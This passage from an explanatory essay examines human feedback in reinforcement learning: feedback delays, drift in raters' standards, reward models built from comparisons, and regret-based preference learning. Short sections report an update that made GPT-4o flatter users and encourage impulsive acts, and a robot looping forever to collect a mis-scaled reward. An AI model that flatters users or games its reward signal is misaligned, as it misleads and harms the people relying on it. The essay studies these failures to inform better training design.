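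*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes two ways to use these shares. The program can weight its predictions for the recent actions by their credit, add them up, and compare the total with the feedback. Or it can add up the credited feedback for each action and use the total as that action's score. With the second method, one press worth 1 gives the sit a score of 0.5. Deep TAMER gives every action in the window the full score of 1 but makes a smaller correction for an action with less credit.

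All of these methods need repeated presses to identify the right action. If the dog does something different after each sit, credit for sitting builds up while the rest is spread across the other actions. But if it always barks after sitting, barking gets credit every time, just as it would if an owner were slow with the biscuit.

The choice of distribution is partly guesswork. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* says that the best one remains unclear and that designers often assume all delays within a normal range of reaction times are equally likely. MacGlashan and colleagues made this assumption when they set up TAMER on their robot, using a range of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The professional in Lazarowski and colleagues' study took a second to click on average, which would be too late for the action to get any credit under that range.

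### Shifting the credit back

COACH handles the delay in two steps. It first assumes a fixed reaction time of six decisions, or 0.198 seconds, so it never credits feedback to the latest actions. It then uses its eligibility trace, $e$, to pass some of the credit further back. At each decision, the program shrinks the old trace and adds the action from six decisions ago:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla_{\theta}\,\pi(a_{t-6} \mid s_{t-6})}{\pi(a_{t-6} \mid s_{t-6})}$$

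When the trainer gives feedback, $f$, the program changes its policy by $\alpha f e$. For ordinary praise and criticism, MacGlashan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95, so each earlier decision gets 5 per cent less credit than the one after it.

This suits a trainer who reacts in 0.2 seconds, because the intended decision gets the most credit. If the trainer takes 0.8 seconds, the intended decision is 18 decisions further back. Its weight is $0.95^{18}$, or 0.40, and about 60 per cent of the credit goes to decisions the robot made after it.

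The robot can still learn, because consecutive decisions are often the same. If it drives forward for half a second, it chooses "forward" about 15 times in a row, so much of the misplaced credit still goes to the right action. The error does more harm when the robot has just changed actions.

Recent systems still have to deal with these delays. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) used TAMER's method for recorded voice feedback, with a gamma distribution that gave little credit to older actions. In *GUIDE* (2024), trainers rate continuously, so they don't have to decide when to press a button, but their hands still lag behind the game and each rating belongs to a slightly earlier moment. *Teaching Robots Like Dogs* (2026) avoids the problem because its robot learns from demonstrations instead of ratings.

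### Slowing the agent down

Another solution is to give the trainer more time. Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*, built the Washington State virtual dog that moved slowly when it was unsure. The dog learned with SABL, which treats feedback as evidence about what the trainer wants, so at each step it had a probability, $p_a$, that each action was the best one. The program measured its uncertainty by the entropy of these probabilities:

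$$H = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$$

Entropy is zero when the program is certain and highest when all the actions seem equally good. In the simplest version, the time per step was

$$T = \theta_f + (\theta_s - \theta_f)\,H$$

where $\theta_f$ is the shortest step and $\theta_s$ sets how far uncertainty lengthens it. Suppose $\theta_f$ is 0.5 seconds, $\theta_s$ is 2 seconds, and the dog has two possible moves. If both seem equally likely to be right, the step takes 1.54 seconds. When the dog is 90 per cent sure of one of them it takes 0.99 seconds, and at 99 per cent it takes 0.58. Peng and colleagues also designed a version that followed an S-shaped curve and one that simply switched between two speeds.

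Sixty people used only reward and punishment to teach the dog to follow commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". Each person trained two dogs that behaved differently, one after the other, in the same three simulated homes. The adaptive dog did better than fixed-speed dogs on several measures, and its changes of speed encouraged people to give more feedback where it was most uncertain. GeekWire reports that the adaptive dog gave the best overall results for accuracy and training time.

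Peng and colleagues wanted slower steps to give people time to think and a reason to respond, but slower steps should also help more of the feedback reach the move it was meant for. A reaction that takes 0.8 seconds usually falls within a step of 1.54 seconds but comes too late for one of 0.58 seconds. With SABL, a late press can cause two errors. The next move gets the praise, and the move that deserved it appears to have received no feedback, which can count as evidence against that move.

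The benefit could therefore have come from more feedback, or from feedback that was better considered or better placed. The method also works only when the task can be paused while the trainer thinks, as when a virtual dog stops in a doorway. It would not work for a car rocking between two hills, which cannot stop halfway up.

### Delays that a shift cannot correct

If a trainer always took half a second, a shift of 15 decisions would solve the TurtleBot's problem. A designer could measure each trainer's usual delay and set the shift to match. This would correct for differences between people, which were large among Browne's owners, but not for variation in one person's timing, which was large even for NC State's expert. A window or trace can allow for that variation only by giving some credit to the wrong actions.

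The delay may also depend on what the learner does. A move that is hard to judge probably takes longer to rate than an obvious mistake. If Browne is right that people make an experienced dog wait for its praise, the delay grows as the learner improves. A window that suited the start of the lesson would then match ratings to the wrong actions later on, and the ratings would seem inconsistent even if the trainer's standard had not changed. This could explain some of the inconsistency that Ji and Chen found in people's ratings.

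Reward given in anticipation, as when Sophie's teachers rewarded a bowl still on the shelf, is a different problem because it is for an action that has not happened yet. Shifting the credit back in time would move it further from that action, and a window that starts at 0.2 seconds gives no credit to future actions.

The program needs to be told that the reward was a hint and what it referred to, as Sophie's teachers did by clicking on the bowl. Extending the window forwards would not be enough, because the robot might not pick up the bowl for another ten moves, or ever. Slowing the agent down does not supply that information either, and a pause before each move might even encourage people to give more hints.

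## Does the trainer's standard stay still?

An action that earns a treat early in a lesson may earn nothing later, even if every reward is linked to the action the trainer meant it for. Reward drift is a change over time, intended or not, in the feedback a trainer gives for the same behaviour.

### Four causes that look alike

Suppose a dog gets fewer and fewer treats for sitting. The trainer may have raised the criterion, so that a slow sit no longer counts, or may be thinning out the rewards, which means giving fewer of them for a behaviour the dog already knows. Tiredness or boredom could also be the cause, or the trainer's idea of a good sit may have changed without the trainer noticing. A log of the treats might look much the same in all four cases.

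One way to tell them apart is to show the trainer old behaviour again, for example by having the dog repeat a slow sit and a quick sit that both earned treats on the first day.

| Cause | The slow sit | The quick sit | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion raised on purpose | Earns nothing | Earns a treat as before | The trainer can state the old and new criteria |
| Rewards thinned on purpose | Earns a treat less often | Earns a treat less often | The trainer still calls both sits correct |
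| Fatigue or boredom | Gets fewer or more careless responses | Gets fewer or more careless responses | Feedback recovers after a rest |
| Unnoticed change of standard | May earn less or more | May earn less or more | The trainer believes nothing has changed, and a rest makes no difference |

The test is imperfect because a trainer who judges improvement would also stop rewarding the slow sit once the dog usually does better.

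What Breland and Breland called "instinctive drift" is a change in the animal, not the trainer.

### Changes within a session

In their two volunteer studies, Loftin and colleagues split each session at its midpoint and classified the trainer's strategy in each half. People kept to one strategy in 84.7 per cent of the 144 sessions in the first study and in 92 per cent of the 83 sessions in the second. The most common change in the first study, seen in 6.9 per cent of sessions, was from mostly rewarding correct moves to punishing wrong ones as well.

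Loftin and colleagues suggest that once the dog was mostly right, these trainers singled out its mistakes to preserve what it had learned. Fatigue would not explain this change, because a tired trainer should respond less. Trainers switched from an active strategy to ignoring most moves in only three of the 227 sessions.

These figures may overstate how constant people were. A strategy counted as changed only when a response rate crossed one half, so someone who went from punishing 95 per cent of wrong moves to punishing 55 per cent would count as unchanged. The task also had only one right move for each position of the rat, so a trainer's idea of a good move had little room to shift.

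Similar clips got very different scores in Ji and Chen's game data, but erratic rating could explain that. Their test of a five-second window is better evidence of drift. Agents did worse when the method compared ratings from any point in the session instead of only within that window, which suggests that people's ratings are more consistent over a few seconds than over several minutes.

### Dogs that get food after only some clicks

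Most trainers who use a clicker say that food should follow every click. Others skip the food after some clicks because they think uncertainty keeps a dog keen. *Partial rewarding during clicker training does not improve naïve dogs’ learning speed* (Cimarelli, Schoesswender and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods with 30 pet dogs that had never heard a clicker. An experimenter shaped each dog to put both front paws on a wooden board. Half the dogs got food after every click, and the other half after 60 per cent of clicks.

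The partly rewarded dogs needed a median of 32.5 clicks to learn the task and the others needed 39.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. Individual dogs needed from 8 to 194 clicks.

Cimarelli and colleagues also tested the dogs' mood. Each dog had learned that a bowl in one place always held food and a bowl in another was always empty. After the last clicker session, the experimenter sometimes put the bowl between the two places. A dog that expects food there should run to it quickly. The partly rewarded dogs were slower to reach a bowl in the middle, which the researchers interpret as pessimism.

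The evidence for pessimism is weak because the groups did not differ significantly once the researchers adjusted for how fast each dog ran to the full and empty bowls. The experimenter also had to check a list after each click, which may have delayed the food for the partly rewarded dogs. And these dogs got partial rewards from the start, whereas a trainer who thins out rewards usually waits until the animal knows the behaviour.

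Every dog heard a click when it met the criterion, even when no food followed. A trainer could likewise give a program one signal for "correct" and another for the reward, so that anyone reading the log could tell whether a missing reward meant a mistake.

### Observers who drift

Behaviour analysts often rely on people to record what a child or patient does. They call it "observer drift" when an observer starts to apply the same definitions less reliably. In *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, Taplin and Reid (1973) trained 18 students to code videos of mothers and children. Training ended when a student's records agreed at least 70 per cent with a prepared standard on two consecutive days. The students then began what they thought was the real data collection, while the researchers secretly kept measuring their accuracy.

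Agreement fell by an average of 16 per cent as soon as training ended, and then levelled off. It fell even among students who knew that the researchers would check a random fifth of their sheets. In a group with announced checks on two days, agreement rose on those days and dropped again afterwards.

These students could evidently still apply the code more accurately when they expected a check, so at least part of the decline came from taking less care rather than from a change in their standard. Some of the first drop may also have been chance, because training stopped after two good days.

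Observers' standards do not always drift. *Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system* reports almost no change over nine months of data collection, but it cites an earlier study of athletes' behaviour that found drift after one week and after four weeks.

Behaviour analysts also measure treatment integrity, or how closely the person giving the rewards follows the plan. *Renewal of challenging behavior in an intensive outpatient clinic* lists three mistakes that can bring back a problem behaviour: withholding a reward that the patient has earned, giving one for no reason, and rewarding the problem behaviour itself. But in *Parametric evaluation of procedural fidelity level with combined errors during differential reinforcement*, O'Neill, Rey and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that a common treatment can work despite a few missed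 or unearned rewards.

Lapses can have ordinary causes. In *Supporting the Conversational Behavior of Adolescents with Autism Spectrum Disorders with Self-Monitoring*, an experimenter was supposed to prompt three adolescents to choose a topic, but did so only 40 to 67 per cent of the time in the first phase. The researchers attribute this to interruptions, such as a colleague walking in. After the experimenter reviewed the protocol and got feedback from a peer, overall adherence in the next phase was 96 to 98 per cent.

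### Annotators who change their answers

Annotators, the people who label data for machine learning, also contradict themselves. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, and on average people changed their answers to these repeated choices 6 to 20 per cent of the time. They were less consistent when the choice was harder.

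Random inconsistency could account for much of this. Models fitted to each session's answers agreed less with one another when the sessions were further apart, which is evidence of drift, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Many people also came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. Keswani and colleagues could not tell whether these people were tired or had worked out what mattered to them.

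Other studies have found low consistency over time. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people relabelled texts after a long annotation job. Agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.51 for experts and 0.39 for non-experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some of the changes may have been improvements, since people who learn from the job should correct their early labels.

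In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their new scores agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.68) more closely than with their own earlier scores. They had either become more careful or moved towards a shared standard.

Drift can affect one part of a judgement and not another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) compared annotations that one reader made of the same myths months apart. The reader divided the texts in much the same places each time but gave the segments different labels.

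Signs of fatigue are also hard to interpret. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports that the median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, while all three annotators gave longer runs of the same label. They may have been tired, but practice also makes people faster. They also worked about as fast on tweets they agreed about as on tweets they disagreed about.

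### How drift can hide improvement

Suppose a program's outputs improve over five batches, from an average quality of 4 in the first to 8 in the last. The person rating them compares each output, of quality $q$, with the average of its batch, $m$:

$$\text{score} = 5 + (q - m)$$

If the outputs within each batch are equally good, every score is 5. A model fitted to the pooled scores predicts 5 for an output of quality 4 or quality 8, so its predicted reward does not depend on quality.

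In practice the outputs in a batch would vary. Suppose each batch has one output half a point below its average and one half a point above, which score 4.5 and 5.5. Within a batch, an extra point of quality earns an extra point of score. But the variance in quality is 0.25 within batches and 2 between them, so a straight line fitted to all the scores has a slope of only

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 2} \approx 0.11$$

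The model underestimates the effect of quality by a factor of nine, although the rater was perfectly consistent within each batch.

### Giving recent feedback more weight

The simplest remedy is to give old feedback less weight, but this does little in this example. If each batch counts half as much as the next, the slope rises only to 0.18, because the trainer's standard was still changing in the latest batches.

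Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply the idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For each pair, DPO calculates a number, $h$, which is higher when training has made the answer people preferred more likely relative to the one they rejected. Their version, NS-DPO, minimises

$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma(h_i)$$

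where $t_i$ is the time of comparison $i$, $T$ is the present, and $\sigma$ converts $h$ into a probability. Here $\gamma$ discounts the past instead of the future. If it is 0.95, the latest comparison has a weight of 1 and one made 50 steps earlier has a weight of 0.08.

In tests with a sudden change of preferences, NS-DPO predicted the new preferences up to 20 per cent more accurately than methods that did not account for time. The advantage was greatest when the change was recent and affected most of the data. When preferences did not change, NS-DPO did as well as ordinary DPO. The researchers simulated all the changes, for example by switching from one reward model's labels to another's or by gradually blending American survey answers into German ones, so the tests do not show how well the method follows people who really change their minds.

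NS-DPO gives the latest feedback the most influence because it assumes that the latest preferences are the ones to learn. But if the rater is tired, the latest feedback may be the worst. The theory also assumes a limit on how much preferences change in total and some data from every period. Even then, halving Son and colleagues' bound on the error takes about 16 times as much data, compared with four times for standard methods when preferences are constant.

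A change in strictness that affects both answers equally doesn't change which one people prefer, so NS-DPO is useful mainly when people start to prefer the other answer.

### Estimating the rater's standard

Another remedy treats the standard as a hidden variable. The model assumes that each score is the sum of a fixed evaluation and an offset, $b_t$, that changes over time:

$$f_t = H(s,a) + b_t$$

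In the example, the offset falls from 1 in the first batch to −3 in the last. Once the model has estimated the offset, the fixed part rises with quality, as it should.

This assumes that the drift affects all scores equally and that each period contains outputs of varying quality. If every output in a period is equally good, we can't tell from the scores whether the standard rose as fast as the quality or the rater never cared about quality.

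I-SABL already estimates one such hidden variable, the trainer's habits of silence, and Loftin and colleagues say their model could be extended to let those habits change. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes a reward model that infers a person's current preferences from examples and also uses response times. It proves that response times can resolve ambiguities left by the choices alone.

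### Repeating old items

A designer can also measure drift directly by using old items as anchors. Suppose an output of quality 4 from the first batch reappears in each later batch without affecting the average, and its score falls from 5 to 4, 3, 2 and then 1. Adding the lost points back to the other scores in each batch gives averages of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, which rise along with quality.

This works if the rater does not recognise the anchor, its merit has not changed, and the rater has become stricter about everything else to the same degree as about the anchor. If the learner is live, a trainer who sees it repeat an old mistake may think it has got worse and scold it for that. Using a recording that the trainer knows is old would avoid this problem.

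A small set of repeated examples may not reveal a real change in a trainer's standard. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled wording from research papers, and one of the labels was "annoying". On 80 hidden repeats, one annotator gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times, with no significant trend towards or away from "annoying". Yet the second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for recent papers rose from 5.6 per cent in the first batch to 10 per cent in the second, labelled on a different day. Because the label is so rare, 80 repeats include too few examples of it to show whether the standard changed.

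The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for annotators whose labels drift. Taplin and Reid's results suggest that hidden checks would be more accurate than announced ones, but neither kind can show whether a change in labeling was deliberate.

### When the trainer meant to change

If the trainer changed the standard deliberately, as part of shaping, then discarding old feedback loses some of what the trainer taught. For example, a trainer might first prefer a step towards the cupboard to sitting still, and later prefer touching the handle to stepping towards the cupboard.

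A learner that keeps only the later judgement learns that touching beats stepping, but not that stepping beats sitting. If it starts across the room, out of reach of the handle, the remaining feedback gives it no reason to set off. NS-DPO with $\gamma$ at 0.95 would also nearly discard the first judgement, because it gives a comparison made 100 steps before the latest a weight of only 0.006.

Old rewards slow some learners down. In the pigeon's lesson, for example, the learner had to stop preferring the slight turn to the full one. If the program stored each reward with the criterion that applied at the time, the learner could drop that preference and still keep the information that a slight turn is better than none. The trainer knows when the criterion goes up, so the interface could include a button for reporting the change.

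## What follows for language models trained on human feedback

A company that trains a chatbot usually has many annotators rather than one trainer who raises a criterion and could report the change. The annotators typically see a prompt with two finished answers, pick the better one and move on to another prompt.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

In an example from a 2026 statistical survey, also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, two language models were asked who the South African president was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person judging preferred that answer.

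A reward model turns many such choices into scores. It gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model then converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Two answers with equal scores each have a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. If $y_w$ is the answer a person preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected, training adjusts the scores to minimise

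$$-\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The chatbot then learns to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the model it started as.

The formula assumes a fixed evaluation because its reward, $r(x,y)$, depends only on the prompt and the answer. The date, the annotator and how well the chatbot usually does don't affect it, so a comparison from the first week counts as much as one from the last. The formula doesn't assume a fixed scale, though. Adding five points to every score changes nothing, because only differences between scores matter.

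### What annotators know about the learner

Some difficulties of training a dog or a robot do not arise with language models. The program stores each choice with the answers it refers to, so feedback from a slow annotator is still matched to the right answers. A chatbot that gives one answer and stops cannot keep collecting reward by repeating a positive reward cycle. An annotator who has to pick one of two answers cannot gradually reduce the praise as the model improves.

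The case for policy-dependent feedback is also weaker for language models. In the virtual-dog experiment, people who rated the dog's step knew how it had behaved earlier. An annotator usually sees two answers with no history, and the answers may come from different models.

Annotators can still have beliefs about what a model is able to do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether such beliefs change which behavior people prefer in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. In each comparison, participants chose between two videos of a simulated self-driving car, one showing fast driving that could end badly if the car carried it out imperfectly and the other showing slower, safer driving. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing.

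People who had seen the crash favoured the safer driving more than those who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third group. Each group had 46 people, and the analysis used only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. Judging by their written comments, the crash lowered people's opinion of the car's skills, but it may also have made them more cautious about driving in general.

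This is the closest evidence of policy dependence in comparisons. It concerns people's beliefs about what the car might do next, but a finished answer to a single question has no next step. Such beliefs should matter more when someone judges part of a longer task, such as an agent's first few steps in repairing a program.

An agent can perform worse in such tasks when the annotator is wrong about its abilities. Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent walking through a grid with cliffs. An agent that never slipped earned 7.92 on average when the simulated annotator knew this, and 3.47 when the annotator assumed that half its moves would be random. When half the moves were random, the agent earned −7.36 with an annotator who knew this and −8.45 with one who believed it never slipped, because the second annotator had approved of paths too close to the edge. However, an agent that moved at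 random a tenth of the time did better with an annotator who believed it never slipped than with one who knew how often it did.

### What cancels in a comparison

Suppose an annotator would rate answer A at 7 and answer B at 5, and the Bradley–Terry scores are the same numbers. A month later the annotator has become stricter and takes three points off everything, so A would get 4 and B would get 2. In a comparison, the change disappears:

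$$\sigma(7-5) = \sigma(4-2) = \sigma(2) \approx 0.88$$

Separate ratings lack this protection. If the annotator rated B in the first month and A in the second, B has a 5 and A has a 4. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on ratings by minimising the squared difference between each rating and the model's prediction. A model trained this way on these two ratings would score B higher than A.

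Now suppose that the annotator's values change. The score is accuracy plus $w$ times detail. Answer A has 4 for accuracy and 1 for detail, while B has 3 and 4. At first the annotator ignores detail ($w = 0$), and later counts it as much as accuracy ($w = 1$):

$$\sigma(4 - 3) = \sigma(1) \approx 0.73, \qquad \sigma(5 - 7) = \sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$$

The annotator used to prefer A and now prefers B. If half the comparisons come from each period, A wins about 43 per cent of them. The reward model would then score B 0.3 higher than A, which matches neither the old standard nor the new one. Ratings have the same problem, averaging 4.5 for A and 5 for B.

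Comparisons therefore help with the rater who judged each batch of outputs against its own average, because that rater applies the same standard to two answers from the same batch, but they do not help when people's preferences change.

### Evidence on ratings and comparisons

Developers mostly train on rankings. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they often keep ratings as extra data. Even when annotators can mark an answer as much better or only slightly better, developers usually reduce this to which answer the annotator preferred.

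Annotators can both score answers and compare them. In *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, annotators score each of two answers from 1 to 5 and then mark their preference between them on a five-point scale. Counting the strength of each preference did not change how the models ranked, but the finer scale made annotators more confident in their choices.

Recent evidence favours comparisons over individual scores, though it often concerns models that act as judges. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) checked reward models for robots against human judgements of 1,000 test cases. Its own model's judgements had a correlation of 0.55 with people's when it compared two attempts and 0.42 when it scored one at a time. The other models' correlations were also higher for comparisons.

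Comparisons have faults of their own. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of language models as judges, reports that comparing answers amplifies small differences in tone or style. The results can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Some information about quality is lost, because a choice between two bad answers looks the same as a choice between two good ones.

Metz and colleagues got good results from several kinds of feedback in simulated tasks. But a program gave all the feedback, with random errors but no drift, so the experiments could not test the main advantage of comparisons.

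### Regret instead of total reward

Researchers also ask people to compare clips of behaviour, such as a few steps by a robot. Most assume that people prefer the clip with more reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one closer to the best possible behaviour. Knox and Stone, who had devised TAMER, both worked on the paper.

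If the outcomes of actions are certain and later rewards count in full, the regret of a clip is

$$V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $V^*$ is the value of a state under the best possible policy. Suppose a robot is four steps from its goal and each step costs 1. A clip of two steps towards the goal contains a reward of −2, and so does a clip of two steps away from it. But the regret of the first clip is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0, while that of the second is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4.

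The regret of a single action is the negative of its advantage under the best policy, where advantage is $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. This regret doesn't change as the learner improves, so it is still a fixed evaluation. COACH instead measures advantage against the learner's current policy.

Knox and colleagues taught 50 people the rules and payoffs of a game about a delivery van and collected 1,812 comparisons of short clips. The regret model predicted people's choices with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to probabilities of roughly 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the actual choices, so the improvement was modest. The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the total-reward model when there were few comparisons, but both always did when there were many.

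### When a program mistakes an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret, a designer who assumes they judge by total reward will fit something close to the optimal advantage, $A^*$, and treat it as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) analyses what happens when an algorithm then maximises the learned function.

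With a perfect estimate, the mistake does no harm. The best action in every state scores 0 and the others score less, so only a policy that always picks the best action reaches the highest possible total of 0. Learning is easy because the immediate score already shows which action is best. Potential-based reward shaping gives the same scores when each state's potential is its true value.

But comparisons between clips of equal length do not determine the zero point of the reward. The cancellation that protects them from a stricter annotator also means that a reward model can be too high by any constant. Suppose the robot is one step from its goal. Stepping away has an advantage of −2, since it wastes two steps, and stepping back has an advantage of 0. If the model scores everything 1.5 too high, the two moves earn −0.5 and 1.5, so each round trip gains 1. This is another positive reward cycle,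 and the robot can pace back and forth for ever instead of entering the goal for a single reward of 1.5.

Maximising the mistaken reward and taking the highest-scoring action performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs in small grids. The best total available from a loop correctly predicted which method would do better in 73 of those 75 runs. Adding clips that continue after the task has ended, with no further reward, moved the best scores closer to zero. Knox and colleagues conclude that the mistake is "not ruinous" on average, but warn that it can make an agent seek or avoid the end of a task for no good reason. A program that followed the regret model made all the comparisons in these simulations.

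The analysis also reinterprets how developers train chatbots. They usually treat each answer as if the conversation ended there. This is odd if the annotator's score is a reward, because an answer can cause trouble three turns later. If the score is an advantage, the annotator has already taken those later turns into account, and the same training method is correct. As with TAMER, this works only if people foresee the consequences.

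If a developer added up the same scores over a whole conversation, and every polite reply scored above zero, the chatbot would be rewarded for keeping the user talking.

### Learning a policy directly from comparisons

If comparisons reveal advantages, a designer can skip the reward model. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) starts from a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards the policy for staying varied, in which an action's advantage is proportional to the logarithm of its probability under the best policy. The method puts these log-probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy to make the preferred clips more likely, without a separate stage of reinforcement learning.

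*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) argues that regret should also depend on the policy that produced the behaviour, so it replaces $Q^*(s,a)$ with $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$. For example, the regret for walking along a cliff is small if the robot will stay on the path and large if it will fall off. This brings back some policy dependence, but regret is still measured against the best policy.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply this idea to the steps of a language model's reasoning. They point out that DPO, which trains on pairs of answers without a reward model, in effect assumes that the model in training wrote the answers. Their method, RePO, also uses the probabilities that the original model gave to the words it wrote.

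A model with 4 billion parameters won 55.1 per cent of contests on the AlpacaEval 2 test when trained with RePO and 32.9 per cent when trained with DPO, after a correction for length. KTO, another method, which learns from responses individually labelled good or bad, scored 63.9 on a second test, Arena-Hard, where RePO scored 60.1. But the training comparisons were synthetic and language models judged both tests, so the results do not show that people judge by regret.

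### Changing the annotators instead

A designer can also try to make people's judgements fit the algorithm, as Sun and colleagues did when they coached novices to reward a robot arm. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with comparisons in the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). When the screen showed each clip's total reward or its regret, people's choices shifted significantly towards the clip which that measure favoured, with about 40 people in each condition. The display is only a proof of concept, because a designer who could calculate those numbers wouldn't need annotators.

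Teaching people to calculate either total reward or regret also changed their choices, with 10 people per condition. The effect carried over to a new game with different rules for people trained on total reward but not for those trained on regret, perhaps because calculating regret had tired them. Even so, untrained people followed the regret model more closely than trained people followed the total-reward model.

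The easiest change was to reword the question. The researchers asked people which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making", instead of which they preferred. With nine people in each condition, the "immediate outcomes" wording had a small but statistically significant effect, and the effect of the "decision-making" wording was not statistically significant.

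Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the different accounts of preference largely coincide for single answers from a language model, so they expect their methods to help more with longer tasks. They also cite studies in which annotators overrode their own judgement when they believed their responses would train a system. This behaviour fits the view that feedback is a message, and it could affect feedback on single answers too.

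### Refreshing the reward model

A reward model trained on last year's answers may have to score very different answers from this year's chatbot. New comparisons of the current chatbot's answers would therefore help even if people's standards never changed. For example, if early answers contain many errors, people decide most comparisons on accuracy. Once nearly all answers are accurate, people decide more comparisons on tone and detail, and the old data contain little evidence of how they weigh those.

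An improvement after refreshing would therefore not show that feedback depends on the policy. There is also little direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how often to refresh. Dandekar and colleagues recommend alternating between training and collecting new comparisons, and showing annotators what the current model can do before each round, but they did not test the full cycle. Any unfiltered sample of outputs would do, even one from a model that is not fully trained.

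### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Users of a released chatbot also give feedback. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update within days because the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

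The update combined several changes that had each looked useful. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings probably added to the problem because people can favour agreeable answers. It did not publish a comparison without the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

This failure can be explained without drift or policy dependence, because a user who approves of flattery every time judges consistently. A dog trainer rewards a dog for meeting a criterion, whereas a user's rating may reflect only whether the answer was pleasant to read. Cobot's users similarly rewarded whatever amused them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* says that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

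In trials before the release, users seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users and later called this the wrong decision. The case suggests that a few experienced judges can notice something that many casual ones miss. But it is only one case, and it became known because the experts were right. Nobody has reported how often such doubts turn out to be wrong.

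### The case for keeping a fixed evaluation

A designer could accept all this and still use an ordinary reward model. In the delivery game, the total-reward model described people less accurately but worked well once it had enough comparisons. In simulation, mistaking an advantage for a reward rarely changed the result. When annotators compare single answers, shifts in their strictness cancel out, and they have little reason to think about the learner's progress.

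Much training also no longer depends on a person judging each answer. Programs can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on code, and Kim and colleagues credit such checks with notable progress in both fields. These checks give an answer the same mark no matter how good the learner has become.

Something like shaping can still happen through the choice of problems. For their mathematics data, Kim and colleagues had a model attempt each problem eight times and kept only problems with both right and wrong solutions. A problem that the model always or never solved gave them no pair of right and wrong solutions to compare. Tong and colleagues' teacher likewise adjusted the difficulty so that the learner sometimes succeeded.

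However, automatic checks cover only some tasks. Kim and colleagues name customer service, teaching and safety-critical decisions as areas where reliable checks are hard to build. In these areas, developers can use AI judges, which do not get tired. But the order or length of the answers can sway these judges, and a judge trained on human comparisons may inherit the annotators' faults.

### Design choices

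Reliable automatic checks, where they exist, avoid the problems of human feedback. But a model trained with them may not learn what they don't test, such as how to make a correct proof readable.

For other tasks, the evidence favours asking one person to compare two answers at the same sitting, because any change in how strict that person is then affects both answers equally. The person has to read twice as much, though, and may give too much weight to style. A quick rating of each answer, as in *Command A*, would at least show when both are bad.

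Comparisons do not protect against changes in what people value, so developers should record the date, the annotator and the version of the model that produced each answer. Also saving the probability of every word takes more storage and computing. A simpler version of RePO without those probabilities won 51.7 per cent of contests, compared with 55.1 per cent for the full version, but still won far more than DPO.

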